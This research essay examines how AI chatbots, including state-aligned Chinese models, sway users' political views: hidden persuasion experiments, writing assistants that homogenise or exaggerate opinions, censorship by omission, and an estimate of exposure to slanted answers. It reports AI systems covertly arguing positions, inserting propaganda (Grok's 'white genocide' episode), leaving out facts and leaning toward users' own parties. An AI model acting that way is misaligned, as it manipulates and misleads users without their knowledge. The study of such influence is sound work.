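The best evidence on ordinary use comes from an American field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot service they had built, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks, they divided the users at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment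 to everyone, only when the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. One standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a person's view and the average. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted an estimated 1 percentage point of the vote and the open conversation 21.

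One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Rarity explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 after adjusting for users who never encountered the arguments. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

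The hidden persuasion also led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them slightly less willing to recommend it or continue using it, although they did not use it less during the experiment. A more forceful attempt would be easier to notice. In May 2025, for example, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and the press soon reported it.

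Velez and colleagues inserted a few sentences into conversations about other subjects, whereas someone who asks a state-aligned model such as DeepSeek about Taiwan will probably pay attention to what it says about Taiwan. But an official statement may be a poor argument, because the developer wanted to satisfy a regulator rather than convince a sceptical foreigner. One such answer could therefore have more effect than a passing mention of basic income, but probably less than a conversation designed to persuade.

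*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) finds that even the short AI summaries shown with search results shift readers towards the position they present. Many people see these summaries without looking for them, so reading one is closer to ordinary use of AI than debating politics with a chatbot.

Mainstream chatbots may also reinforce people's views more than they challenge them. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) covers 160 ChatGPT users who asked election questions in their own accounts just before the November 2026 American elections. When ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers leaned slightly more towards the user's party. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

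### Help with writing

A model can influence what people write even if they never ask it for an opinion. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha gave 60 Indians and 58 Americans four short writing tasks in English, such as describing a favourite food or festival. Some of them saw GPT-4o's suggestions as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

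The suggestions made Indians' and Americans' writing more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The Indians moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the reverse. Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali without AI often described worship and other rituals, while those who used AI wrote more generally about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

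The AI affected more than people's choice of subject. One task was to write an email asking a manager for two weeks' leave, which gave people little reason to mention anything specifically Indian or American. A simple program correctly identified the writer's country for 83% of the emails written without AI, but only 60% of those written with it. This is some of the most direct evidence that a foreign model can make people in different countries express themselves more alike. But the sample was small, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the Indian writers cared any less about the rituals they left out.

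Writing help can change opinions too. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, people who wrote with an opinionated model moved towards its view.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied readers of AI-assisted text in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main experiment, 1,501 British writers explained their views on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version, which the writers could edit. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident.

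The three models, including China's DeepSeek, distorted readers' impressions of the writers to almost the same extent and usually in the same direction. However, the proposals concerned British politics, where China's content rules have little relevance. The similarity between the models suggests that shared training methods can affect how people express political opinions, whichever country the developer is in.

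Commercial pressure favours AI text that exaggerates writers' opinions. Writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, but they preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases and edited it in only 23%. Warning them about the exaggeration made no reliable difference. When the researchers selected AI text that exaggerated opinions less than half as much, writers preferred it in 49% of cases, down from 59%. If only one company fixed the problem, it could therefore lose customers to its competitors.

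A model can also change the opinions of people who have never used it, through the text it writes for others. In a separate experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-written text moved opinions by 1.4 points more than human-written text did. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had most changed how the writer came across.

### Chinese state media as the nearest comparison

*Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of exported political content. People in 19 countries watched real government-funded videos from China and the United States. More than 6,000 people took part, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. One group watched four videos from the Chinese channel CGTN, another watched four from American outlets such as Voice of America, and a third watched two from each country. A control group watched nature videos, according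 to Domino Theory.

The Diplomat (2024) reports that 16% of the control group preferred China's political system to the American one, compared with 54% of those who had watched four Chinese videos. Many participants may have had no firm opinion about the two systems. They also answered soon after watching, so the result does not show how many would have given the same answer a month later.

The experiment guaranteed an audience, as the experiments with persuasive chatbots did. Chatbots have the foreign audience that CGTN lacks, but most of their users use them for other purposes.

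The results for CGTN's videos cannot be applied directly to DeepSeek's answers, because the content also differs. A broadcast gives every viewer the same message, and CGTN chooses stories that present China well to foreigners. A chatbot responds to a question the user chose and can answer follow-up questions, and the user may already trust it because it has helped with homework or code. These features could make its political answers more convincing than a video. But many of the official statements that models repeat are stiff and defensive, and a refusal contains no argument.

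### Omissions, and the missing experiment

An omission can be harder for users to question than an argument because they may not see any sign of it. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that DeepSeek, when asked whether Chinese technology is safe, gave polished assurances that the technology is reliable but left out relevant information.

In *Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload* (2025), telling people how complete their information was made them less resistant to new facts and substantially affected how far they explored search results. Someone who mistakes a censored answer for a complete one probably has less reason to look further, but the experiment did not use censored chatbots.

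No published experiment appears to have given people outside China a censored or state-aligned model and measured what they believed afterwards. Several studies have used Chinese models. One used Qwen to argue about British politics, and another had DeepSeek follow the researchers' instructions on basic income. Neither tested the effect of the politics that the developer had built into the model.

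A suitable trial could recruit people in countries such as Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia, and give each person one of three versions of the same open-weight Chinese model for several months:

- the model as its developer released it;
- a version retrained to answer sensitive questions openly, with the same ability at ordinary tasks;
- the original model with a notice whenever an answer leaves out something important.

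Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of the political alignment, and comparing the first and third would show whether users are misled mainly because they don't know that something is missing. Before and after using the model, participants would answer questions about facts such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown, their opinion of the Chinese government, and wider values such as the importance of free speech. Half of each group could use the model as they liked, to show the effect in everyday life. The other half could research assigned political subjects, to show the effect when people do see the model's answers on these subjects.

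If its measurements were as precise as those of Velez and colleagues, the trial would need about 5,600 people per comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take only about 650.

### How often users see slanted answers

Without such a trial, it is still possible to make a rough estimate of exposure:

slanted answers per month = users abroad × conversations per user × share about politics × share of those with a slanted answer

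The number of users is the hardest figure to find. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that DeepSeek claims more than 600 million users, but does not give the number who live outside China or use it regularly. The main case below assumes 50 million regular users outside China, each having 40 conversations a month.

The figures on what people ask are better, though they come from Americans using Claude. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* finds that politics made up about 0.5% of conversations in April and May 2026, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. A broader count by Anthropic, cited by Velez and colleagues, put politics, public policy and social issues at 5.75% of conversations in late September.

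Surveys can make political use look much more common because they count people instead of conversations. Someone who asks an AI one question about a candidate and hundreds about work counts as a political user. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the survey question.

The main case assumes that 10% of answers are slanted, close to the rate that CEIAS found in English across all its topics. At the low end, *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 2.4% of DeepSeek's answers in traditional Chinese were labelled as propaganda. At the high end, Mediaweek (2026) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time.

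In the main case, the total works out to 4 million slanted answers a month (50 million × 40 × 2% × 10%). The table shows the results of changing one term at a time.

| Term | Low | Main case | High | Slanted answers a month, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users abroad | 10 million | 50 million | 200 million | 0.8 million to 16 million |
| Share about politics | 0.5% | 2% | 5.75% | 1 million to 11.5 million |
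| Share of those slanted | 2.4% | 10% | 53% | 1 million to 21 million |

The total ranges from 48,000 slanted answers a month, with all three terms at their lowest, to 244 million, with all three at their highest. The highest total is unrealistic because the 53% comes from questions about ten false claims favourable to China, while the 5.75% includes conversations about any country's politics. If 0.1% of conversations touched on subjects as sensitive as those claims, a 53% failure rate would produce about 1 million slanted answers a month.

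The sum also counts some slant that users would have encountered anyway. In simplified Chinese, the same 2025 study labelled 6.8% of DeepSeek's answers and 4.8% of an OpenAI model's answers as propaganda. Switching from the OpenAI model to DeepSeek would add only 2 percentage points to the share of answers labelled propaganda, and the gap disappeared in English.

In the main case, the average user abroad gets about one slanted answer a year. This is less exposure than in the American field experiment, where the chatbot brought up basic income with the average user two or three times in eight weeks and hardly changed anyone's mind. Even if every slanted answer had the full effect of an openly persuasive conversation, a month's use would shift the average user's views by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

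But many users are far from the average. A history teacher who has 40 conversations a month, 30% of them about politics, would get about 14 slanted answers a year at the same 10% rate, and might pass some of them on to students. People who follow politics closely are usually hard to persuade, so the effect may be greatest on those who know little about a subject but need to write or teach about it. A student who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo, for example, has no earlier opinion to weigh against a false description of him.
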